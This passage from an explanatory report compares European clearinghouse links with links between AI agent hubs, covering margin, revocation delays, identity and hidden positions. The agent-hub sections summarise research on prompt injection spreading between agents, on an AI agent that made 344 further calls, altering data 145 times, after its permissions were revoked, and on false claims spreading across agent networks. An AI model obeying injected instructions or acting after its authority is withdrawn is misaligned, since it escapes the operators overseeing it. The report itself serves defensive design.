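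Clearinghouses cover these gaps with extra charges on participants, cash reserves or smaller discounts for positions that offset each other. They also tell each other when they change their methods. From the data it received, ESMA found no significant risk that margin calls between clearinghouses would exceed what they collected from participants.

But clearinghouses sometimes held too little to cover their exposures to each other. According to the ESRB, SIX x-clear reported that in a 12-month period its coverage had fallen below its exposure to EuroCCP at least once and to LCH Ltd twice. Most of the other linked clearinghouses reported no such cases.

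How serious the shortfalls were depends on the standard. If SIX x-clear checked its coverage on each of about 250 trading days a year, a margin designed to cover 99% of days would fall short two or three times, so one or two shortfalls would be normal. But under ESMA's guidelines, collateral between clearinghouses should withstand extreme but plausible conditions, a stricter test under which even two shortfalls are a concern. The number of shortfalls also doesn't show how large they were.

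A shortfall becomes a loss only if the other clearinghouse fails before covering it, and neither EuroCCP nor LCH Ltd failed. ESMA wrote in 2016 that no link had "raised any specific issues" since its authorisation under EMIR. The ESRB's 2019 report also mentions no loss. The Italian bond link was open throughout the 2007–09 financial crisis, but both of its clearinghouses survived. This record is some evidence that links work well in ordinary conditions and when only participants fail, but very weak evidence about what would happen if a linked clearinghouse failed.

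### Different collateral and default rules

Two linked clearinghouses might accept different kinds of collateral. If one takes bonds from its participants and must post cash to the other, it has to sell or lend the bonds to raise it, perhaps on a day when many others are doing the same. The clearinghouses could agree on one list of acceptable collateral, although some participants would then have to change what they hold. They could also pay another firm to exchange one kind of collateral for another, but the link would then depend on that firm.

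CC&G and LCH SA kept the extra margin for their link as cash at central banks, where it was safe and immediately available. In LCH Ltd's links with EuroCCP and SIX x-clear, the clearinghouses kept the extra margin at an international securities depository, under a pledge that let the clearinghouse holding the claim take the collateral if the other failed.

The clearinghouses also had different plans for the failure of a linked partner. LCH Ltd would have managed the partner's positions much as it would manage a failed participant's. If CC&G failed, LCH SA would have immediately ended every trade that crossed their link, including its contracts with its own participants, and settled the difference in cash. CC&G would have done the same if LCH SA failed. This would stop losses from growing, but firms that had done nothing wrong would lose trades they were counting on, and CC&G's participants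 would lose far more of their business than LCH SA's.

If a firm that participated in both clearinghouses failed and both clearinghouses survived, each might still sell the firm's securities at the same time, pushing down the price and increasing the other's losses. The ESRB noted that EMIR did not require clearinghouses to exchange information or coordinate in such a default. Several large clearinghouses had begun to practise their default procedures together, which helps them prepare but doesn't oblige them to coordinate in a real default.

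### Who pays when a clearinghouse is in trouble

A clearinghouse that exhausts its normal resources enters recovery and uses emergency powers in its rulebook to share losses among its participants. If this isn't enough, the authorities can take control, which is called resolution. Recovery and resolution were designed for a clearinghouse and its participants, and it was unclear in 2019 how they would apply to a linked clearinghouse.

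One emergency power lets a clearinghouse pay participants only part of the gains it owes them. Suppose clearinghouse 1 owes €40 million to its participants and €10 million to clearinghouse 2, but has a loss of €10 million to share. It could reduce every payment by 20%. Clearinghouse 2 would then receive €8 million and still have to pay €10 million to its own participants. Because clearinghouse 2 isn't in recovery, its rules may not allow it to reduce those payments. If it can't find the missing €2 million, it may default.

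Clearinghouse 1 could instead exempt clearinghouse 2 and take the whole €10 million from its own participants, whose payments would fall by 25%. LCH Ltd's rules worked broadly like this in 2019. They protected the linked clearinghouse by making LCH Ltd's own participants bear more of the loss, which could make LCH Ltd's recovery less likely to succeed.

The ESRB considered three ways to write the law. The first would protect each clearinghouse completely from its partner's recovery. Firms that belonged to both might then rush to move their positions out of the weaker one, weakening it further. The second would treat linked clearinghouses as one during a recovery and share the losses among all their participants. This would remove the reason to move positions, but it would deliberately spread losses across the link. The ESRB also thought it would be so complicated that it might amount to a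 ban on links. The third would generally keep the two apart but make special rules for firms that belonged to both. That would be legally difficult and could penalise firms for joining a second clearinghouse. The ESRB didn't recommend any of the three and asked lawmakers to decide.

The EU adopted a recovery and resolution law for clearinghouses in December 2020. The ESRB's criticism was of an earlier draft, so it doesn't by itself show that the final law has the same gap.

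### Why derivatives are harder to link

Share trades in Europe normally settle in two days, which ends a clearinghouse's exposure to its partner clearinghouse on that trade. Derivatives can last for years, so the exposure can too. The ESRB reported that 37% of the interest-rate swaps at LCH Ltd had a term of more than two years, and that some ran for 50 years.

The difference builds up quickly. Suppose participants on one side of a link buy €10 million more than they sell every day. For shares, about €20 million of trades would be open at any time. For five-year swaps, with 250 trading days a year, the total would reach €12.5 billion. The possible loss is much smaller than either figure, since it depends on how far prices move, but the surviving clearinghouse would have far more contracts to replace. (Some repos also last a long time, so bond links aren't free of this problem.)

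Swaps that firms trade privately are also harder to replace than shares. A clearinghouse can buy or sell most shares on an exchange, but it usually has to auction these swaps among its own participants. Linking shrinks this pool of bidders because some firms give up their second membership and, after a transition period of perhaps 90 days, have no duty to take part. If one linked clearinghouse fails, the other might have to hold an auction within a few days for a book of contracts that took years to build up and is larger than any participant's.

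Swaps also require payments between the clearinghouses every day as prices change. A clearinghouse can wait for its partner's payment before paying its participants, leaving them without the money, or pay first and risk not being repaid. Either choice can be expensive when sharp price moves make the payments large.

These problems explain why no link for privately traded derivatives existed anywhere at the time of the ESRB's report. EMIR's specific rules on links cover only securities and money market instruments. They don't prohibit derivatives links, but the ESRB thought the uncertainty might be discouraging clearinghouses from proposing them. Cœuré had seen no demand for such links in 2015. Europe's only link for exchange-traded derivatives, between LCH Ltd and SIX x-clear's Norwegian branch, dated from 2009. The two exchanges involved announced that they would end the link's derivatives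 business in June 2019.

### Preferred clearing instead of new links

European clearinghouses set up no new links in the years after EMIR took effect. Cœuré found this surprising in 2015 and suggested that clearinghouses were still busy with authorisation and that participants hadn't yet understood the benefits of links. The second explanation became less convincing over time. There were still no new links by 2019, even though an EU trading law had given clearinghouses new rights to request access to trading venues from January 2018.

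Several venues let in additional clearinghouses through preferred clearing instead. A trade goes to the new clearinghouse only if both the buyer and the seller belong to it and have chosen it. Otherwise, it goes to the venue's existing clearinghouse. No trade is split between the two, so neither clearinghouse is exposed to the other. This is the fifth arrangement described earlier, with a rule for trades where the two sides disagree.

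Preferred clearing makes it hard for a new clearinghouse to win business, because a trade goes there only when both sides have chosen it. Suppose firms with 30% of a market's trading choose the new clearinghouse, and firms pair up at random. Only 9% of trades will clear there. A firm that prefers it will still have 70% of its trades at the old clearinghouse, so it will need to belong to both and post margin at both. With a link, the same firm could keep all its trades at the new clearinghouse, but 42% of all trades in the market would cross the link and create exposure between the two clearinghouses. Preferred clearing removes that exposure, but firms lose much of the netting that makes a link attractive.

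The new clearinghouse would do better if a few large dealers chose it, because those dealers are on one side of so many trades. But firms with positions at both clearinghouses had no easy way to recover the netting they lost by splitting their trades. According to the ESRB, ESMA had concluded that EMIR did not allow cross-margining between clearinghouses.

Preferred clearing has continued to spread. LCH (2026) told participants in its share-clearing service that from 22 June 2026 they could choose LCH for Euronext's markets in Amsterdam, Brussels, Dublin, Lisbon and Paris, as they already could in Milan. Oslo was the only Euronext market that LCH Ltd reached through a link. So at least one of Europe's share links was still in use in 2026, though the clearinghouse at the other end isn't named in the notice. The notice covers only Euronext's share markets, so it isn't evidence about the link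 for Italian bonds or the links that serve other trading venues.

Britain's departure from the EU made LCH Ltd a non-EU clearinghouse, so its links with EU clearinghouses now depend on EU recognition as well as on its agreements with them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2987* (2024) requires firms with large enough derivatives positions to keep an active account at an EU clearinghouse for interest-rate contracts in euros and Polish zlotys. Most of these firms must also clear a minimum number of trades there. The aim is to reduce dependence on clearinghouses outside the EU, mainly in London. A firm that also keeps clearing in London will have its positions split between two clearinghouses. The regulation also exempts trades that result from compression from the duty to clear. This makes compression easier and could help firms shrink some of those positions without linking the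 clearinghouses.

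## What a link between agent hubs would pass on

A link between two agent hubs lets an agent enrolled at one act through the other without enrolling again. The second hub then depends on the first hub's checks. If the first hub admits a fraudster, reports a revocation late, or falls under an attacker's control, the damage can reach agents at the second hub, even if neither hub has promised to pay the other anything.

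### What the second hub relies on

Before hub 2 accepts an agent from hub 1, it needs information about who runs the agent, what that operator allows it to do, how it has behaved before, and who will pay if something goes wrong.

An agent's identity is harder to establish than a person's. A person can prove who they are with a fingerprint, a device or a secret, but anyone who controls an agent's software can copy or replace it. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that standards developers therefore treat agents as temporary software and tie each one cryptographically to the person or organisation it acts for. Hub 2 can verify that tie, but it still relies on hub 1's check that the organisation is genuine.

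The link also has to pass on permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, gives the example of a financial adviser's agent that collects a user's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. None of the three can vouch for the user everywhere. In the paper's method, the agent exchanges its credential from one organisation for a new one at the next, which still names the original user.

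By 2026, the components of a standard for this existed, but nobody had combined them into a workable specification. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), older systems for sharing logins assume a stable human user who logs in once, whereas an agent can start other agents and send a task through four or five organisations.

Reputation is the least portable of the four. Hub 2 may not know how hub 1 calculates its scores, and an operator with a bad record can return under a new name unless its identity persists. The promise to pay depends on the contract and could come from the operator, an insurer or hub 1.

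### One task across two hubs

Suppose operator X, a food importer at hub 1, tells its agent to book refrigerated storage for up to $5,000. Operator Y, a warehouse company, belongs to hub 2.

| Step | What the other side can check again | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| X enrols at hub 1 | Nothing | Hub 1 checked that X is a real company |
| X sets the $5,000 limit | Hub 2 can verify the signature on the limit | The limit is still current, and the agent hasn't spent the money elsewhere |
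| X's agent sends a request across the link | Hub 2 can check the credential, its expiry date and the latest revocation list | The agent still runs the software that hub 1 approved |
| Y's agent offers storage for $4,200 | Hub 2 can compare the price with the limit | Both agents mean the same thing by "refrigerated" |
| Y's agent reports that the goods have arrived | Hub 1 can verify that the report came through hub 2 | The goods are in the warehouse and cold |
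| X pays | Y can confirm that it has the money | Someone will pay X if the goods spoil |

A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that it is true. Most entries in the last column therefore need other evidence, such as a reading from the warehouse's thermometer.

### Weak admission

Under full mutual recognition, every hub accepts every agent that any other hub has admitted, so a fraudster needs to get past only one hub and will look for the least careful. Suppose five linked hubs each wrongly admit 1% of fraudulent applicants, and their mistakes are independent. A fraudster who applies to all five has a 4.9% chance of getting in. If one of the five wrongly admits 20%, the chance rises to 23%. It would still be 20% if the other four never made a mistake.

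The web has worked this way for decades. A browser checks a website's certificate, a signed statement linking the site's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, the organisations that sign these statements, and traditionally any authority could vouch for any site. In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month but did not announce it, and the Google certificate still worked in late August. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had received it, over 99% of them in Iran. Google's choice of a careful authority did not protect these users, because their browsers also trusted DigiNotar.

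After the false Google certificate became public in late August, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. The longer-term remedy was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that nobody can alter without being detected. Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in such logs since 2018. A site's owner can search them for certificates it never requested. The logs make it much harder to keep a false certificate secret for weeks, though they don't prevent one from being issued.

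Linked hubs could log their credentials in the same way, and X would then notice if hub 2 issued one in X's name. But a web certificate shows only who controls a name. A log of agents' credentials would not expose a fraudster who enrolled under its own name at a careless hub.

Hubs can also restrict which agents each partner may vouch for. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose a system in which each organisation issues credentials only for its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners, with no authority above them. They simulated eight organisations and ran 14 kinds of attack against two of them, using five language models, with up to 75 trials of each attack. In one attack, an organisation vouched for another organisation's agent. The models refused to cooperate in 75% of trials without defences, while the system stopped every attempt when the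 restriction was in place.

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, though Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the figures for three attacks instead of measuring them. For the other 11, it rose from 40% to 80%. Together, the checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before.

The measurements used real language models in a simulated network that simplifies the border between organisations. When a request moved from one organisation to another, the system checked only whether the receiving organisation had cut off the partner, then applied its rules to each attempt to read or change data. It did not check the sender's credential again, so the results provide little evidence about full re-checking at a border.

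Hub 2 can re-check a signature with little effort, but re-checking a company takes much more work. If hub 2 investigates every operator itself, it repeats hub 1's work, and operators lose much of the convenience of a link. As a compromise, hub 2 could rely on hub 1's check for purchases up to, say, $100 and do its own check above that. Hub 2 could also cap the total value of business it accepts from each partner hub. This would limit the damage a careless partner could do, but honest operators would have to wait once their hub reached the cap.

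### Slow revocation

Suppose hub 1 revokes an agent that takes 600 actions a minute, and hub 2 downloads hub 1's revocation list every ten minutes. If the revocation comes at a random moment, it reaches hub 2 five minutes later on average, after the agent has taken about 3,000 more actions. In the worst case, the agent takes 6,000. If a third hub copies the list from hub 2 on its own ten-minute schedule, the agent takes 6,000 more actions on average before the revocation reaches that hub.

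More frequent checks reduce the number of actions but create more traffic and delay.

| How hub 2 checks | Average further actions | Checks per day |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the list every ten minutes | 3,000 | 144 |
| Downloads the list every minute | 300 | 1,440 |
| Downloads the list every second | 5 | 86,400 |
| Asks hub 1 before every action | Almost none | 864,000 for this agent alone |

According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), live checking adds a network step and a longer wait to each transaction, which is acceptable in most cases. An agent that acts ten times a second may be an exception. With live checking, if hub 1 goes offline, hub 2 must either block all of hub 1's agents or let them act unchecked.

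Short-lived credentials avoid the need for a revocation list. If each credential expires after one minute and hub 1 refuses to renew it after a revocation, the agent takes about 300 more actions on average. But hub 1 must renew every agent's credential 1,440 times a day, and if hub 1 went down for more than a minute, all its agents would be stopped at hub 2. *Beyond DNS* (2025), a proposal for an index of agents, combines expiry dates with revocation lists. It advises users to discard saved copies of an agent's details before the shortest-lived credential in them expires.

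The arithmetic assumes that hub 2 acts as soon as it receives the list. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They sent revocation notices to two receivers, each with four gateways, on real cloud servers, and blocked the path between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored its notice, but of the 225 calls in the test, 112 reached its gateways and all 112 were allowed. When the researchers restored the path, the gateways refused every call. The fraction allowed, just under half, reflects how the researchers divided the calls, so it doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice.

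In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, an AI agent chose its own next steps after a revocation. Where the gateways had applied the revocation, the agent tried 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. Where they had not, it made 344 calls, which changed files or databases 145 times. The researchers conclude that a revocation is complete only when every gateway confirms it and separate evidence shows the agent's actions have stopped. Hub 1 could require both from hub 2, but hub 2 would then have to disclose its gateways and keep records for each one.

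An operator may also reduce a permission without withdrawing it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its buying agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Reid and colleagues suggest checking again just before the agent commits, and adding a cooling-off period in which the company can cancel. The cooling-off period delays every sale, even when the company doesn't want to cancel.

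Two hubs can each enforce a limit correctly and still let an operator's agents exceed it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two agents that share permission to buy one item. Each buys one without breaking its own limit. Likewise, X's agents could spend the full $5,000 limit at each hub. Dividing the limit into $2,500 per hub would prevent this, but the agent could not then book the $4,200 storage. Reserving the money centrally before each purchase would solve both problems but require another live check.

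Revocation can also remove too much. An agent may have permission from two companies when only one withdraws it. *VERA* (2026), a proposed revocation system, would cancel only that grant and leave the agent active if it still has another. But it would also have to revoke an agent that loses its last valid grant, even if the loss happens at another organisation. Linked hubs would therefore have to pass on where each permission came from as well as whether it exists.

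### Spreading faults

A valid credential doesn't make an agent's messages safe. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, the system stopped about half of the prompt-injection attacks whether or not its checks were on, because the harmful instructions were in data that an approved agent read. Such attacks also happen outside laboratories. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempted injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though that count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

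Combining protocols can create further openings for attack. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simplified models of eight pairs of connected protocols and had a program search for short sequences of steps that break a security rule. It found violations of 30 of the 43 rules they examined. For two linked groups of agents that use A2A, it found violations of two of the four rules. In their model of A2A alone, an agent could pass on more authority than it had received, because the protocol doesn't limit this.

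These results show what the models permit, not how often attacks happen, and the protocols don't require all 43 rules. Zheng and colleagues also ran 80 tests on real software, but only nine covered combinations and none covered an A2A-to-A2A link. They found that no protocol assigns responsibility for enforcing security across the boundary, so the operators of two linked hubs would have to agree on who is responsible.

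Epidemic models help to show when a bad instruction spreads. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a simple version:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that read each message, and p is the chance that a reader follows the harmful instruction and passes it on. If R is below 1, an outbreak usually dies out. If it is above 1, one compromised agent can start an outbreak that keeps growing.

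Linking two hubs can push R above 1 even if it was below 1 at each hub. Suppose an agent's messages reach 20 other agents at its own hub and p is 4%. R is then 0.8, and one compromised agent leads to an average of five compromised agents, counting itself. If the link adds ten agents at the other hub, R rises to 1.2, even though each hub could have tested its own network and correctly found that outbreaks die out. To keep R below 1, the link could add at most four agents.

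In the model in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026), extra connections raise R if each agent sends as much over each connection as before. If each agent must divide a fixed amount among its recipients, R stays the same. A limit on each agent's total messages could therefore let a hub add links without raising R. The limit wouldn't help with a public forum, where one post reaches everyone.

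Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents. In one set, where a third of exposed agents adopted a false claim, the chance that it reached at least seven agents rose from 4.6% when each agent had 16 connections to 19.6% when each had 30. But connections also let agents correct one another. If each agent is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, an agent needs 16 connections for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. Cutting connections to keep false claims from spreading could therefore make ordinary answers worse.

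They also measured how false claims spread among six copies of a real model, grok-4.3. The average number of neighbours that accepted a claim rose from 0.67 when each agent had two connections to 1.67 when each had five. The share that accepted it was always one third, because the researchers told each agent how reliable its sources were and it followed those numbers exactly. The experiment confirms that wider exposure leads to more adoption under fixed rules, but it doesn't show how easily agents would mislead one another in normal use. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats R as something to estimate for each deployment, so two hubs could not rely on a published value to judge whether their link is safe.

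Cutting the link between two hubs may not stop problems from spreading between their agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, models agents that can affect one another through both technical connections and persuasion. If persuasion alone can sustain an outbreak, separating the technical networks doesn't contain it. Agents at two unlinked hubs might still read the same forum, for example. Separation also doesn't protect them from a fault in a language model that both groups use. The paper's parameters are illustrative, so it describes possible mechanisms but doesn't estimate the size of the risk.

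A failing hub can also send false confirmations. If hub 2 wrongly reports that Y's warehouse has received the goods, hub 1 may release X's payment even though the goods are not there. Hub 1 can ask for a receipt from the delivery company before it releases the money, but X and Y then have to wait for the receipt. Software that reports an agent's model and instructions can also give false information, because a compromised computer can report the approved versions while running others.

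Hub 2 can reject everything from a partner that can no longer be trusted. Nguyen and Husain tested this with a partner that was distributing harmful instructions. Cutting it off raised the share of attacks stopped from 37% to 93%, and the judges reached no verdict in four of the five remaining trials. But a cutoff also harms honest users. When browsers rejected DigiNotar, the Dutch government had to replace certificates on many of its own services, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give it more time. Linked hubs would need rules for tasks already under way, so that a cutoff didn't leave X's frozen food sitting on a dock.

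### Who pays, and where clearinghouses are a poor guide

If hub 1 acts as a clearinghouse and guarantees X's debts, hub 2 has a financial claim on hub 1, which carries the risks that European clearinghouses manage through margin. A hub that only relays and checks messages creates no such claim. If it fails, tasks may be left unfinished, but its partner has no contracts to honour for years afterwards and can refuse new requests immediately.

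In another respect, a link between agent hubs is harder to manage than one between clearinghouses, because harm in opposite directions doesn't cancel as debts do. Two clearinghouses can have a small net exposure despite heavy traffic. But if an agent from hub 1 leaks a customer's file at hub 2 and an agent from hub 2 deletes a database at hub 1, there are two losses. Neither loss has a market price from which to calculate margin each day, and payment can't undo the leak.

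The law may not assign these losses clearly either. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the developer of a model, the firm that adapts it and the firm that uses it each know only part of what could go wrong. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but give the others a share of responsibility that reflects their knowledge and control. Two hubs would add more parties to this chain.

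*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard that its authority was revoked. X might therefore have to pay for some of the 3,000 actions the agent took after X withdrew permission.

The hubs could agree in advance on a deadline that divides the loss. Hub 1's side could bear the loss for the first minute after hub 1 publishes a revocation, and hub 2 could bear any later loss. Suppose each further action costs $2, so the average loss is $6,000, and hub 1 publishes revocations immediately. If hub 2 refreshed its list every ten minutes, hub 1's side would pay $1,140 on average and hub 2 would pay $4,860. Refreshing every minute would reduce hub 2's share to zero, which gives it a reason to pay for the extra checks. The hubs would still need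 a way to prove when hub 1 published the revocation, and the agreement would be worth little if hub 2 couldn't afford its share.

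## What each hub fails to see, and how records can be combined

A hub sees only the traffic that passes through it. If an operator divides its business among several hubs, each may see a modest customer rather than a very large one. Each may also see only a few harmless-looking steps of a harmful sequence when a task moves between hubs. Hubs can recover much of the missing information by combining their records, but the combined record often arrives too late to stop anything. Clearinghouses have had this problem for decades, mostly with large positions.

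### Large positions that no hub sees whole

When a participant fails, its clearinghouse must replace the participant's positions, at a cost that rises faster than their size. Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan (2015), in *Hidden Illiquidity with Multiple Central Counterparties*, point out that a clearinghouse may find several dealers willing to take on a $1 billion swap but few willing to take on a $10 billion one, and those few may charge extra for the risk.

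Suppose that closing a position of size x costs 0.01x², because the clearinghouse's own trading moves the price against it by 0.01x on each of the x units. If a firm holds a position of 100 at one clearinghouse, closing it costs 100, and the clearinghouse, which sees the whole position, will ask for 100 in margin. If the firm instead holds 25 at each of four clearinghouses, each asks for 0.01 × 25² = 6.25, and the four collect 25 in all. But when the firm fails, all four must trade at the same time. Together they move the price by 1, so each pays 25 to close its part after collecting 6.25.

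In this example, K clearinghouses with equal parts of the position collect only 1/K of the margin they need. Glasserman and colleagues call this problem hidden illiquidity, and a clearinghouse would have trouble discovering it from its own history. Glasserman and colleagues argue that a margin model that fits past data well will still set margin too low unless it accounts for other clearinghouses trading at the same time. The American and European rules they examined in 2015 did not require models to do this.

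Firms also have a reason to split their positions. The firm in the example saves 75 in margin by using four clearinghouses, and Glasserman and colleagues prove that an equal split is the cheapest choice whenever all the clearinghouses use the same steeply rising charge. If margin rose in proportion to position size, splitting would save nothing. So the steep charge that protects a clearinghouse with no rivals leads firms, when there are rivals, to move part of their positions where that clearinghouse can't see them. ICE Clear Credit, then the largest clearinghouse for credit default swaps, raised its margin steeply above certain thresholds to discourage large positions. A dealer could respond by reducing its position or by moving part of it to another clearinghouse.

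A dealer can't split its positions among clearinghouses entirely as it likes, because both parties to a trade must belong to the same clearinghouse and clients may prefer a particular one. But nearly all the major dealers belonged to the major swap clearinghouses, so they still had a lot of freedom in how they split their positions.

### Charging for what a hub can't see

Glasserman and colleagues' remedy is for each of K identical clearinghouses to price a position as if it were K times as large. With four clearinghouses, the charge becomes

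x × 0.01 × (4x) = 0.04x²

Each clearinghouse then collects 25 on a position of 25, which is what closing it will cost when all four trade at once.

The charges needn't be equal. Suppose two clearinghouses charge F1·x² and F2·x², and the true cost of closing the whole position is G·x². They collect enough if

1/G = 1/F1 + 1/F2

With G at 0.01, one clearinghouse could charge 0.04x² and the other about 0.0133x², where x is the position it holds. A firm with a total position of 100 would minimise its margin by placing 25 at the first and 75 at the second. The first would then collect 25 and the second 75, which is exactly the margin each needs. The first clearinghouse sees less of the firm's position, but its steeper charge makes up for the part it doesn't see.

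This works only if both clearinghouses agree on G. Suppose the first believes G is 0.01 and the second believes it is 0.005, and each keeps adjusting its charge to cover the loss it expects. The first clearinghouse's share of the position falls from 33% to 20%, then to 11% and 6%, and keeps shrinking. The clearinghouse with the lower estimate ends up with the business whether or not its estimate is right.

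Two more conditions matter when clearinghouses differ in what they know or clear. First, each must be able to infer a firm's whole position from the part it sees, though in an extension of the model these inferences need only be right on average. Second, if some contracts clear at only one of the two clearinghouses, closing those contracts must not move the price of any contract the other clears, including contracts that clear at both.

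The remedy also overcharges firms that don't split their positions. A firm with its entire position of 25 at one clearinghouse would pay 25 in margin, even though closing the position would cost only 6.25. Glasserman and colleagues therefore suggest that clearinghouses start from a cautious assumption and reduce margin for firms that disclose their positions elsewhere. They would also like clearinghouses to include one another's actions in stress tests and in rehearsals for a default. *Systemic risk in markets with multiple central counterparties* offers a model for such tests, in which emergency measures at one clearinghouse can cause losses at others through shared members.

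Agent hubs would face the same problem if they guaranteed debts or deliveries. Suppose an operator promises 10,000 hours of computing, split evenly across four hubs, and then fails. Each hub tries to buy 2,500 replacement hours on the same afternoon, but each set its margin assuming it would be the only buyer.

### Barings and its two exchanges

The London merchant bank Barings collapsed in February 1995. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Nick Leeson, who ran the bank's futures business in Singapore, had lost £827 million through unauthorised trading by 27 February. Closing his positions raised the total to £927 million, more than twice the bank's equity.

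Barings had authorised Leeson only to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which both listed futures on Japan's Nikkei 225 share index. This involves buying on one exchange and selling on the other, so a fall in the index costs the trader almost nothing overall. Leeson's Singapore positions would have been fairly safe if he had held opposite ones in Osaka, but he didn't. By 23 February he had bought more than 61,000 Nikkei futures, and his holdings made up 49% of all open contracts for March, according to Kuprianov's *Derivatives Debacles*.

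SIMEX, the Singapore exchange, had noticed the size of these positions and asked Barings' treasurer about them that month. He assured the exchange that the bank could meet its obligations, because he believed that positions in Osaka offset the ones in Singapore. The Osaka exchange routinely published a list of its most active traders' positions, but Kuprianov writes that SIMEX officials apparently never consulted it. The two exchanges were competing for market share and had little contact. SIMEX had also relaxed its position limits for Barings, which accounted for a large share of the exchange's trading in Nikkei contracts.

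The Barings case differs from the margin example in two ways. First, SIMEX saw a huge position and accepted an unverified story about the other half, whereas each clearinghouse in the model sees a position that looks small. Second, SIMEX later reported that Barings' deposits covered the cost of closing its positions there. When Kuprianov wrote, it was not known whether the Osaka exchange had lost anything. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals may fail to compare records even when half of the information they need is public, but it doesn't show that split positions leave exchanges short of margin.

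Barings' weak internal controls contributed more to the collapse than the exchanges' failure to share information. Leeson controlled both the trading and the record-keeping in Singapore, and Barings sent his office £742 million without checking his requests against his positions. The bank was entitled to see its own accounts on both exchanges and could have compared them itself, so better communication between the exchanges would have been a second line of defence.

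When Barings collapsed, its Singapore business held about $480 million in margin for 16 American firms. It had booked most customers through the group's London securities company, and SIMEX had only one combined account for all of them, so it couldn't tell whose positions were whose. The customers had to reconstruct their own dealings from paperwork, and some waited more than three weeks for their money.

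### What a link hides

If a link between hubs lets an operator reach everyone from one hub, the operator may stop splitting its dealings and move them all there, and that hub then sees its whole position. But the partner hub sees less of the operator than it would if the operator participated there directly. The European Systemic Risk Board describes participants behind a linked clearinghouse as "masked", because their clearinghouse represents them.

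Suppose operator P at hub 2 owes $40 million to participants of hub 1, and operator Q, also at hub 2, is owed $38 million by participants of hub 1. After netting, hub 1 has a claim of $2 million on hub 2. Hub 1's books would look the same if a thousand small operators at hub 2 owed $2,000 each. But hub 2's ability to pay depends heavily on P, which may never have appeared in hub 1's records.

Operators that keep both memberships can still split their positions between the hubs. Hub 1 then sees only the part they hold with it directly and can't separate the rest from hub 2's total. The European Systemic Risk Board thinks it would help if linked clearinghouses constantly exchanged the positions of participants they have in common. But it expects rivals not to share information about participants, partly because doing so could breach confidentiality and partly for commercial reasons. A competitor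 could use a list of a hub's largest customers to try to win their business. The hubs would probably keep this information to themselves unless a link came with a duty to share it.

Delegation between agents causes a further kind of masking. When a task crosses the link from hub 1 to hub 2, the agent that receives it may divide it among several others, but hub 1 records only the outgoing request and the returned answer.

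### Chains that cross several hubs

Suppose an operator's task takes k steps, and each step passes through one of several unconnected hubs. If hub 1 carries a share s1 of all steps, hub 2 a share s2 and so on, and if each step's route is independent of the others, hub 1 carries all k steps with probability s1 multiplied by itself k times. The chance that some hub sees the whole chain is

s1ᵏ + s2ᵏ + s3ᵏ + …

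If each step of a chain is routed independently, in proportion to the hubs' traffic shares, then with four equal hubs, 25% of two-step chains and 0.4% of five-step chains stay within a single hub. If one hub carries 70% of the traffic and three others carry 10% each, the figures are 52% and 17%. The large hub handles nearly all of that 17%, since a hub with 10% of the traffic sees only one five-step chain in 100,000 from start to finish.

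These shares are invented, and independent routing is a strong assumption. An agent may well reuse the hub it has just used, because it already has a connection and perhaps a balance there. The last column of the table shows the results if each step stays at the previous step's hub 80% of the time and otherwise goes to any of the four hubs at random.

| Steps in the chain | Four equal hubs, independent routing | Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, independent routing | Four equal hubs, steps tend to stay |
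|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| 3 | 6% | 35% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 17% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 3% | 23% |

Operators' habit of using the same hub thus matters more than the number of hubs. But that habit doesn't protect against an operator that wants to hide something, because such an operator can send each step through a different hub.

Linked hubs are more likely than separate ones to see a whole chain, because both hubs handle a step that crosses the link. If each operator belongs to one of four equal hubs at random, a hub sees the whole chain unless two operators in a row belong elsewhere. In a two-step chain, the middle operator's hub always sees both steps. In a five-step chain, which joins six operators, the chance that at least one hub sees every step is about 21%, compared with 0.4% for separate hubs. But the hub still has to recognise the steps as one chain. If its partner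 masks its own operators, the hub can't tell whether the operator that received the second step also sent the third.

An observer doesn't always need the whole chain. In de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's freight example, the original instruction and the final booking are enough to show that the price exceeded the ceiling. If both records carry the same task number, there is a 25% chance that one of four equal hubs has both, however many steps lie between them. It is better still to send a signed record of the ceiling with the task, because the hub that carries the booking can then check the price on its own, provided that it refuses bookings without such a record.

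### Which harms one hub can catch

A travelling record works for limits on a single action but does little against harm that can be seen only when someone adds up or compares many actions.

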